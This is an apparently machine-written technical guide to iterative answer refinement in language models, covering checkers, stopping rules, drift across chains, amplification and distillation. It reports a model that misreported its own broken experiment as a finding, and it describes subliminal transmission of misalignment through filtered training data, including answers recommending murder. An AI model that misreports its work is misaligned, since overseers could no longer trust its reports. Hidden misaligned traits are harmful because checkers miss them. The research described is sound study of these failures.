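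### Why a checker matters more than the number of rounds

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so repeated revision doesn't necessarily increase the share of right answers. Suppose half of a large set of answers are right, and each round corrects 10% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. Half will still be right after a hundred rounds. If a checker blocks nine in ten of the harmful changes and lets every correction through, about 78% of the answers will be right after ten rounds, and the share will keep rising towards 91%.

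In practice, repeated revision can make answers worse. Between the second and third rounds on RefineBench, 19.1% of DeepSeek-R1's results went from correct to incorrect, and only 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. More rounds like this would have been harmful, but a checker that could tell the two kinds of change apart would have produced a gain from the same revisions by keeping only the corrections.

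Besides blocking bad changes, a checker can give the next worker new information. A failed test shows the input on which the program broke, and the Lean compiler in the *MathForm* loop reports the line it rejected. Without a checker, the next call to the same model has only the task, the last answer and the model's existing knowledge.

Extra rounds of search helped the model in *TableSeek*, a 2027 conference paper by Tian, Li and colleagues, because each round brought back text the model had not yet seen. The model looks through hundreds of tables in different formats for the one that contains the answer to a question. It guesses some search terms, reads previews of the tables they turn up, and rewrites the terms based on what it reads. For instance, it might search for "capital" and notice that a table has a column called "seat of government" instead. Once it has picked a table, it tries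 to answer the question from it, and moves to the next candidate if the evidence is missing. With a limit of five steps, it tried the right table for 41.6% of the questions, about the same as the best conventional method, which ranks the tables once. With ten steps, it did so for 50.7%.

However, the model based its final answer on the right table for only 43.1% of the questions. For another 7.6%, it tried the right table but then moved on because its check failed, which more searching would not fix. For the remaining 49.3%, it never tried the right table.

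### Code that can fail and reports that cannot

Programming suits refinement because the computer rejects many wrong answers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 built an operating system from an empty folder. An engineer gave the model the task, and it directed more than 1,000 subagents, separate model calls that each took on part of the work. They wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows and an installer.

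Anthropic chose this example and has not described how often tests failed or how many revisions each part needed, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed. The example does show that a very large number of small rounds can produce one working product when the parts have to run together. If a driver is faulty, the machine won't read its disk, even if the subagent that wrote the driver was confident in it.

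A research report has no such test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at the research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of their own regular tasks and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Because the experiment ran without crashing, nothing forced the model to recheck it.

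Hong and colleagues found a similar problem when Fable 5.1 designed a chart. The model had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it included too much information for the chart to communicate well. One of Epoch AI's designers produced a clean and simple version. A model that misses such clutter while drawing may also miss it when reviewing. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none of the six yet met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

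More time does not fix this. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements of the scientists who had set the problems. Weak self-checking and noting a problem in the text without solving it were among the most common faults. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra came first with a median of 1.3 hours. However, the systems differ in ability as well as in time spent. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own ranking should be treated with some caution. The human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality in about two thirds of cases.

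### Choosing the feedback, the drafts and the rounds

A builder should choose the feedback first, since the other choices depend on it. If a program can test the answer, it should run in every round and pass its exact error messages to the next worker. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject should write a list of criteria before the first draft. Anthropic similarly advises users of Fable 5 to supply success criteria that the model can check its results against. The list should be as complete as possible, because the models tested on RefineBench made little progress on criteria they had not received. A fresh call, preferably to a different model, can then check the answer against each criterion separately and point to the passage that meets or fails it.

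An open-ended request to find errors is the weakest option and should be tested before anyone relies on it. When Madaan and colleagues added this step to sequential refinement, o3-mini's score on AIME 2025 rose from 73.1% to 77.9%, but gemini-2.5-flash's score on AIME 2024 fell by a point.

Next, the builder should test the checker on its own, using answers from the intended kind of task. Twenty answers known to be right and twenty known to be wrong are enough to reveal a serious weakness. If the checker accepts the wrong answers nearly as often as the right ones, extra rounds will mostly add computation, and a person should review a single draft instead.

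To choose the number of drafts, it helps to generate 32 answers to each of a few sample problems and count how many are right. If a share p of drafts is right, the chance that n independent drafts include at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When 3 of 32 drafts are right, as on the first and third of the hard AIME questions, p is about 9%. Eight drafts include a right one about 55% of the time, 16 drafts 79% and 32 drafts 96%. The extra drafts help only if the checker or the summary can pick out the right one. When most drafts are right, one is enough to start a chain. When none of the 32 is right, the builder should try a different model, provide more information or split the question before generating more drafts.

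Two revisions are a sensible start. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly all of its small gain on RefineBench by then, and with feedback Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 94.3%. The builder can run five or six rounds on sample problems with known answers, count how many answers each round corrects and how many it spoils, and set the limit at the last round in which corrections clearly outnumber spoiled answers. Individual chains may need to stop sooner. As in a relay between people, every worker needs the original task, and the program should keep every version.

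Researchers should then compare the finished procedure with independent attempts that use the same checker and the same total number of tokens. If the independent attempts do as well, they are the better choice, because they can all run at once and mistakes in one can't carry over to another.

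## When to stop, and how a chain of rounds goes wrong

Extra rounds eventually stop helping, and a chain that starts with good answers can end with worse ones. A simple model explains both. Suppose a chain works on a large set of questions. In each round, a worker repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If p(t) is the share of right answers after t rounds, then

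p(t + 1) = (1 − b) p(t) + f (1 − p(t))

The share settles when repairs and losses balance, so that f(1 − p) = bp. Solving for p gives

limit = f / (f + b)

With f = 0.3 and b = 0.05, a chain that starts with half its answers right has 62.5% right after one round and 70.6% after two. The limit is about 86%, and each round closes f + b, or 35%, of the remaining distance to it. The table compares this chain with two others that also have f = 0.3, one that starts from better answers and one with a better checker.

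| Rounds | Start at 50%, b = 0.05 | Start at 95%, b = 0.05 | Start at 50%, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 91.8% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 85.8% | 95.6% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% | 96.8% |

More rounds cannot take a chain past its limit, which depends only on the ratio of f to b. Workers who repair and spoil twice as many answers therefore reach the same limit sooner. A checker that blocks four in five harmful changes, as in the last column, raises the limit.

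*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two parts that a builder can measure:

f = share of wrong answers the checker flags × share of those the worker then fixes

b = share of right answers the checker flags × share of those the worker then breaks

Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the worker fixes half of the wrong answers it gets back and breaks half of the right ones. This gives f = 0.3 and b = 0.05 again. Catching 90% of wrong answers would raise the limit to 90%, but cutting false alarms to 2% instead would raise it to 97%. Better detection achieves little if the worker can't produce the right answer. A model that never learned an obscure chemical fact will probably give another wrong answer unless the checker supplies the fact.

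### What the rates are in practice

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the accuracy they predicted over five rounds closely matched the measured accuracy. Llama3-8B's accuracy ended up at the same level whatever starting accuracy they set, from 0 to 100%. When they simulated a perfect checker by freezing every right answer, accuracy rose towards 100%. But when they asked the model "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics fell, because it abandoned right answers so often that its limit dropped below its starting accuracy.

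In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers 29 open-weight models repaired and how many they spoiled when they revised once without new information. The last column below applies the formula to three of these results.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after one revision | Limit if the rates held |
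|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |

The largest model repaired as large a share of its wrong answers as the smallest and spoiled far fewer right ones, but revision still lowered its accuracy because it started above its limit. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions and for 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

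Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for one more round to help:

f > b × p / (1 − p)

When 75% of answers are right, a round raises accuracy only if the repair rate (the share of wrong answers it fixes) is more than three times the spoil rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). When 95% are right, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate, so a worker who spoils 5% of the right answers would have to repair more than 95% of the wrong ones. A loop that helped last year's model may therefore make a better model's answers worse, and builders should measure both rates again whenever they change the model.

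### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally easy to repair. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong at first, and 25 of those are on questions the workers can never get right. The workers repair each of the other 25 with probability 0.6. The first round still repairs 15 answers, as with f = 0.3 throughout, but the limit is now 69% instead of 86%. A forecast from one round can therefore be far too high. Reitich found a related error on arithmetic problems at five difficulty levels. When the mix of levels changed, a forecast from overall rates was off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a forecast from separate rates for each level.

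The rates can also change as a chain goes on. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked their own work over several rounds flagged more of their wrong answers but also more of their right ones, and they broke more answers than they fixed. The checker may also never detect some kinds of error. In the model in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), the number of detectable errors falls from round to round, while the others remain however long the loop runs.

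Finally, the model treats every answer as either right or wrong, but a report or a plan can be partly right, and it can get clearer while getting less accurate.

### When a text stops changing

Repeated revision often brings a text to a point where further revision changes it little or not at all. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference ten times each. They measured each revision by the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. They counted a text as settled once two revisions in a row had each changed it by less than 2% and its word count by less than 3%.

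All 50 abstracts settled, after 2.4 revisions on average with the default settings and 1.4 with settings that remove most of the randomness. Most also reached an exact fixed point within the ten rounds. With the default settings, the average size of a revision closely followed the curve

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is 0 for the first revision. The part above the floor shrinks by about 60% each round. The floor of 0.7% amounts to about ten characters in an abstract of 1,500, or a comma here and a hyphen there.

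Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated ten of the abstracts on a scale from 1 to 5. Clarity averaged 4.0 for the originals, 4.7 after one revision and 5.0 after ten, while scientific style averaged 3.5, 4.1 and 5.0. It always preferred the last version and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. These texts had mostly stopped changing by the third revision, so it was probably worth revising them three times but no more.

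A worker stops making changes when the answer is right, but also when it cannot tell what is wrong, so a settled text can still be wrong. GPT-5.5 had instructions to preserve every claim and number and to leave good sentences alone, which partly explains why the abstracts settled so quickly. If an original had reported the wrong accuracy figure, GPT-5.5 would have kept the error through all ten rounds by following those instructions.

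A chain can also keep changing without making progress. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that paraphrased a text 15 times in a row fell into short repeating cycles. If version A leads to version B and B leads back to A, every revision may look large. A program that checks whether the chain has settled should therefore compare each new version with all earlier versions.

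### Answers that drift towards the workers' habits

Charlie Steiner worried that answers in HCH would drift as copies of one person passed them to each other, because each copy adds the same habits. Someone who likes elegant theories may pick the most elegant reply, polish it a little and pass it to a copy with the same taste. Such a self-reinforcing pattern, or attractor, can also repair itself, because a copy that receives a slightly unusual message will tend to return a more typical one. Steiner therefore thought that a precise message that brainwashes its reader would make a poor attractor, since a small copying error could ruin it. More durable attractors would look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human tendencies. They could lower the quality of the answers without being malicious, and they might also shift the workers' goals. Some could even be good, if careful reasoning prompts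 more careful reasoning.

Steiner called HCH a psychological "monoculture" because every worker has the same weaknesses and nobody corrects them. Steiner expected this to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger. If the person starts with an unproductive view of a problem, so does every copy. The reply was that several different people could take part, for example by posting on a shared forum.

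Experiments with people support the first part of the argument, at least for memory. In a study by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett from 1932, people took turns redrawing an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl from memory, and it gradually became a cat. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, explained such changes mathematically. Someone who has to recall the width of a fish, for instance, combines what they saw with what they expect fish to look like:

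next width = λ × width seen + (1 − λ) × expected width + random error

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when people see or remember less precisely. With λ = 0.8, only about 11% of the original difference from the expected width remains after ten people. In the long run, what people produce depends only on their shared expectations. But each person in these chains worked from memory. A worker who can reread the task and the evidence has less need to rely on expectations.

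Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for the same effect in chains of 50 language model calls. The models had to rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it. Perez and colleagues measured properties such as toxicity and length, and fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its first:

final value = I + s × first value

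When s is close to 0, all chains end in about the same place and the attractor is strong, while an s close to 1 means the chains stay roughly as far apart as they began. Attraction was stronger for open-ended instructions than for constrained ones, and for toxicity than for length. A model's own tendencies can therefore affect the result most when it is asked to make an answer better without being told how.

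### How much a text loses along the way

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion.

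The loss was much slower through French than through Thai. It was fastest when two models took turns and each round passed through four languages. By the tenth round, only about 5% of the factual statements still agreed with the original.

These chains also partly test the reply to Steiner. With French, a mixed chain of Llama and Mistral models did slightly worse than either model alone. With Thai, it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. In the paraphrasing experiments, alternating between models barely disturbed the cycles. Adding different workers therefore isn't enough to prevent drift, and a weak worker can damage text that a stronger one preserved. People from different fields may differ more than these models do, and they could discuss an answer instead of taking turns rewriting it, which none of these experiments allowed.

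Less randomness and stricter instructions did help. With randomness close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds through French and then held steady. Prompts that spelled out what to preserve also reduced the loss.

Stronger models lose less content, but they still lose a lot. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers and music notation. A model made a substantial edit, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense, and then a separate call to the same model had to reverse it, which would restore the original if done perfectly. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. GPT 5.4 was below 60% after 100 edits and still falling. Developers have since released better models, and progress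 on this test has been fast. The version of GPT-4o in the test, from 16 months before GPT 5.4, preserved only 14.7%.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional edits that each lowered the score by at least ten percentage points, while many other edits were nearly perfect. GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files from its context raised its overall score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code almost intact.

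Wu's abstracts settled but these documents kept getting worse, probably because each edit to them required the model to reorganise the document. When revising the abstracts, GPT-5.5 could leave a good sentence alone. A chain should therefore limit each round to small changes in named passages and have a program copy everything else unchanged.

### Five failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
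|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a wrong draft | Later answers stay close to the first, but workers who have not seen it answer differently | Start some workers with only the task |
| Lost qualifications | The text reads more smoothly while conditions, exceptions or units disappear | Compare the claims with those in the first version, one by one |
| Needless rewriting | Edits continue although the score has stopped rising, or working parts begin to fail | Let workers return the answer unchanged |
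| Inherited error | The same test keeps failing while workers change everything around the cause | Give one worker several rounds on that part |
| False agreement | All workers agree, but they share a model, a draft or a source | Use a different model or method to check |

Anchoring can make help from another model harmful. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, and it got 419 right. After reading worked solutions by Mistral, which got only 173 right alone, Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 answers and made 10 right ones wrong. A weaker model can thus gain a lot from a stronger one's draft, but the stronger model may do better without seeing the weaker one's. Similarly, o3-mini did badly when it received only wrong drafts. The order of drafts also matters. A model choosing among four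 candidates picked the first one 79% of the time, and still did so 67.5% of the time after Reitich shuffled them.

Lost qualifications are hard to find with a simple search. In the story about the lorry, the figure 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Checking the text's length is not enough either. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but with errors.

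Needless rewriting often begins with a false alarm. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes how automatically generated tests can reject correct code and so start another round of changes. It addresses this by discarding tests that come from unreliable reference programs. Even without a false alarm, asking for a revision can break working code. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from Mistral.

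The faulty line that survived 41 players in Ought's relay is an inherited error that nobody had time to find. Such errors may become more common as workers improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68% over three rounds, while DeepSeek's stayed at about 20% after the first. The suggested explanation is that DeepSeek's remaining errors lay in how it had set up the problem, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal them.

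Agreement is useful evidence that an answer is right, but answers can agree and still be wrong. In one of Reitich's tests, four answers from the same model agreed on 91 of 200 problems and were wrong on three of those 91. Problems that always get the same answer from a model are probably easier than average, so the error rate could be higher on hard ones. A formal checker can also miss errors. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models solved puzzles by writing logic programs, and rounds of revision raised their average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, but some wrong programs still passed the check.

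### Rules for stopping

The easiest rule to apply is to stop when the edits become small. The thresholds that Wu and colleagues used are a reasonable starting point for polishing prose, and they don't require a checker. For a proof or a plan, small edits show only that the current worker has run out of changes to make, so the builder should then use a different test instead of accepting the answer.

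If a checker scores each answer, the program can reject any revision that doesn't raise the score. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested this rule on two small models, together with a rule to stop once an answer repeats. The first correction brought most of the gain, and further rounds added nothing. When the program accepted every revision, the smaller model kept improving for three rounds, while the larger one peaked after two.

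A chain that works towards a score may end up fitting the checker's particular questions. *Chain of Summaries* (Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech, 2025) guards against this by dividing its test questions into three sets: one to show the model what its summary is missing, one to choose the best version from all the rounds, and one to measure the result. On one trivia dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 with the chosen summaries, 0.73 with summaries written in one pass and 0.76 with the full documents.

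A builder can also decide whether to revise an answer at all. Zhang trained a small classifier to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. Using it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 80.8% to 86.0%, while revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%. But on a causal reasoning task, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder at 56.1%, when revising every answer would have given 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, and such a classifier needs to be compared with both never revising and always revising before anyone relies on it.

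For answers that no program can score, fresh attempts are the best available signal of when to stop. The builder gives a few workers only the task, preferably with a different model or method, and compares their conclusions with the chain's. If they agree, the chain can stop. If they disagree, another round on the same draft is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, so the next worker should get the exact point in dispute instead. The results on mixed chains suggest using the second model for this comparison rather than having it take turns rewriting the draft.

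Every chain also needs a fixed budget, in case none of the other rules stops it. The repair-and-spoil model gives an estimate. To cover 90% of the distance to the limit, a chain needs

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − f − b)

rounds, rounded up. This comes to six for f = 0.3 and b = 0.05, and to three for Llama-3.1-8B at the rates Zhang measured. The builder should test the chain over the full number of rounds before using it. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 they had preserved 48.3% and 64.1%. When the budget runs out, the program should return the best version it has saved, which may be an early one. If the fresh attempts still disagree with that version, a person needs to see both answers.

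## Training a model on the improved answers

A chain or a tree repeats all its work for every new question. The 121-call tree would need 121 million calls to answer a million questions, which is too slow and expensive for most uses. If developers train a model to give the tree's answers directly, they do most of that work only once. For example, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Compute as Teacher*, had small models write eight answers to a health question and merge them into one, which took nine calls. After training based on the merged answers, the models did at least as well with a single call.

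Training also gives the next round a better worker. In the 121-call tree, the top worker asks three subquestions, and each reply takes 40 calls. If a trained model can answer as well as a 40-call branch, the top worker can put all three subquestions to it and finish in four calls. A model trained on the resulting answers can then replace the whole tree, and a worker with three copies of that model can do the work of 364 calls in four. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says the final model should take about as much computation to run as one trained in the usual way, but leaves open how much computation the training would take.

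### Four processes at once

The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018 uses a human expert H, a model X that learns to answer questions, and a second model H′ that learns to imitate H. X needs too many amplified answers for H to help produce them all, so H′ stands in for H. H′ should need far less data than X because it only has to learn how to choose subquestions and combine the replies.

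Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H asks a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, reads X's replies and gives a final answer. A program records the whole exchange.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program saves each question with its final answer.
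4. X trains on these pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer without asking anything.

X's training targets keep changing, because whenever X improves, the team of H′ and several copies of X gives better answers for it to train on. H′ has to adapt as well. Early on, H's records show how to respond to nonsense from X. These records are little help once X's replies make sense, so H has to keep supplying new examples throughout training. To stabilize the process, Christiano and colleagues had the team use a version of X with weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training steps, instead of the newest version.

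### One question in two generations

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiment was to apply a rule many times. The rule σ sends each of 64 numbers to another, never two to the same place. Suppose it sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 7, and the question is where four steps from 1 lead, written σ⁴(1). H splits such questions by halving the number of steps:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

X can see the whole rule but at first answers at random. H and H′ cannot see the whole rule, but they can look up any single step and always get the right answer.

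In the first generation, the team fails on σ⁴(1) because H′ queries X for σ²(1) and X returns a random number. But H′ can answer the easier question σ²(1) with two look-ups, since σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 6. X trains on many two-step questions about many different rules until it can answer them directly.

In the second generation, H′ asks X for σ²(1) and gets 6, then asks for σ²(6) and gets 7. The team now answers σ⁴(1) correctly, and X trains on this answer and others like it. Afterwards X can give 7 directly. The team then uses X's four-step answers to compute eight steps, and so on up to 63 steps. In the experiment, training was continuous, so these generations overlapped.

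Errors can build up from one level to the next, because the team needs two correct replies from X for each answer. Suppose X fails to learn 1% of what the team gets right at each level. Its accuracy is 99% for two steps and 0.99 × 0.99² = 97% for four, and by the fifth level it has fallen to 73%. X therefore has to become almost perfect on easy questions before it can do well on hard ones. In the experiment, the team's accuracy on two and three steps quickly approached 100%.

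### What the 2018 experiment tested

The other four tasks were to evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest path through a network, and find the label of the group a point belongs to. A hand-coded program served as H. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained X on the correct answers.

X learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers, and needed at most modestly more training steps than the version that saw them. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification required the program that played H to supply 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions, depending on the task. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. The team made three to ten calls to X and H′ for each answer, which took about as much computation as training X on that answer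 ten times.

These figures suggest that a person may need far fewer examples to teach a model by splitting questions than by supplying answers. But no person took part, and each task had a known and exact way to split it. OpenAI left tests with real people for later, explaining that they would have introduced complications. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. They also argued that the team of copies does not have to be efficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model can still improve by learning from them, as long as training loses less than that gain.

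### Where the better answers come from

Christiano and colleagues based their method on *expert iteration*, which Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A neural network called the apprentice produces positions by playing against itself. A slower expert picks a move in each position by searching through possible continuations, and a new apprentice learns to predict those moves. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one. An unguided search with twice as many simulated games won only 56% of games against the original unguided search.

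The expert can recognise a good move because every simulated game ends with a winner. Iterated amplification has no such outside measure. If a person splits questions badly, nothing in the 2018 algorithm corrects this, and X learns the bad answers.

The Hex experiments also suggest that it helps to record more than the expert's final choice. One apprentice learned only which move the expert chose, and another learned what share of its search the expert had devoted to each move. Both predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the second was 50 rating points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. When several drafts of an answer disagree, it may similarly help to record the share of drafts that reached each conclusion.

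Critique-and-revision training gets its better answers from a second attempt. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model answered a request, criticised its answer against a written principle and revised it. The developers then trained the model to give the revised answer straight away. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and the developers used these judgements as the reward.

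*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a newer form of the first stage. A model answers, receives written feedback and revises its answer. Developers then use the revision to train the model to answer the original prompt without feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues describe a closely related method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The teacher is the same model with the feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, in its context. The student learns to match the teacher's prediction for every token, which gives it much more detailed guidance than a single score for the whole answer. They reported better results than with standard reinforcement learning.

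*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced that method and a similar one, and found weaker gains on reasoning tasks than the original papers had reported. Showing the teacher a reference solution barely changed its predictions, so the student had little to learn. The students' answers also became less varied, a sign of memorisation. Developers should therefore check a sample of revisions to confirm that they are better than the first attempts before training on them.

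### Results with and without a checker

When a program can check the final answer, training a model inside a loop of revisions can clearly improve its first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. A model that misses a flaw in a solution can often find it when shown a correct solution, so they first trained a verifier to give the same feedback without seeing one. They then took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its answers using the verifier's feedback. They rewarded only correct final answers.

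| Training | Correct on the first attempt | Correct after 20 rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revision using the model's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revision using the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Additional ordinary training brought no gain, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. Most of the gain in first attempts came from practice at revising, while the better verifier helped mainly in later rounds.

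Health advice has no such automatic marking. Jayalath and colleagues had an unchanged copy of the original model merge the eight drafts and then write at least five yes-or-no criteria describing the merged answer, such as whether it recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checked each draft against the criteria, and a draft that met four of five earned a reward of 0.8. In tests on 500 new conversations, this training raised scores by up to 30% over the original models. For two of the three models, the criteria written by the model worked about as well as those written by physicians. Because GPT-4o also marked the final test, some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o tends to score highly, although it used the physicians' criteria there.

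Training the models to copy the merged answers worked less well than using the criteria as a reward. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.28 with copying and 0.38 with the reward. Progress stopped once training had made the drafts so alike that merging them added little.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also trained a model on its own judgements. Their program searches for labels that do not contradict each other and are chosen so that the model can predict each label from the others. For instance, a model that rates honesty as more harmless than lying will probably also rate correct code above code that cheats its tests. Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of answers this way and used them to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another of Anthropic's models scored this assistant, on average, as highly as one trained with Anthropic's human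 labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The method failed when Wen and colleagues tested it with a hidden preference for poems that mention the sun. The model did no better than chance, because nothing it had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this limit, in which such training succeeds when the pretrained model's expectations are already close to the truth. The training can bring out a concept the model already has, but someone still has to tell the model about an unusual preference. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, let the model label which answers follow them, and check that it has interpreted the principles as intended.

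### Model weights as a hand-off

Training is a third way to pass on work, alongside text and memory. The next worker does not have to read anything to catch up, however many rounds came before, and what it learned in training takes up no room in its context window. The drawbacks are that developers have to run the training and that nobody can read the result. In the example above, a reader of the team's notes can see that σ²(1) = 6 and σ²(6) = 7. After training, X gives only the 7, and it may have reached it in some other way. Nor can anyone simply delete a wrong lesson from the weights, as the next worker could strike out a mistake in the notes.

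Developers should keep the transcripts behind the training answers, which record how the amplified system reached each answer, though not how the trained model reaches its own. For important questions, developers can also run the amplified system again and compare its answer with the trained model's. If the two differ, people can at least read and examine the amplified system's argument.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

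Training can also pass on traits that nobody would find in the transcripts. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of cases, up from 12% before training. They call this *subliminal learning*.

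Another of their experiments is closer to distilling refined answers. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues removed every wrong answer and every visible sign of misalignment. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, and some of those answers recommended murder. The rate for students of normal teachers was less than 1%. A checker that accepts only correct solutions would have accepted all of this training data.

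When Cloud and colleagues put the data from the owl experiments into a model's context instead of training on it, the model's preferences did not change. For traits of this kind, giving a model another model's output in context therefore seems safer than training it on that output.

A simplified calculation shows why training has this effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

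Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher's trait and normally moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a single small training step.

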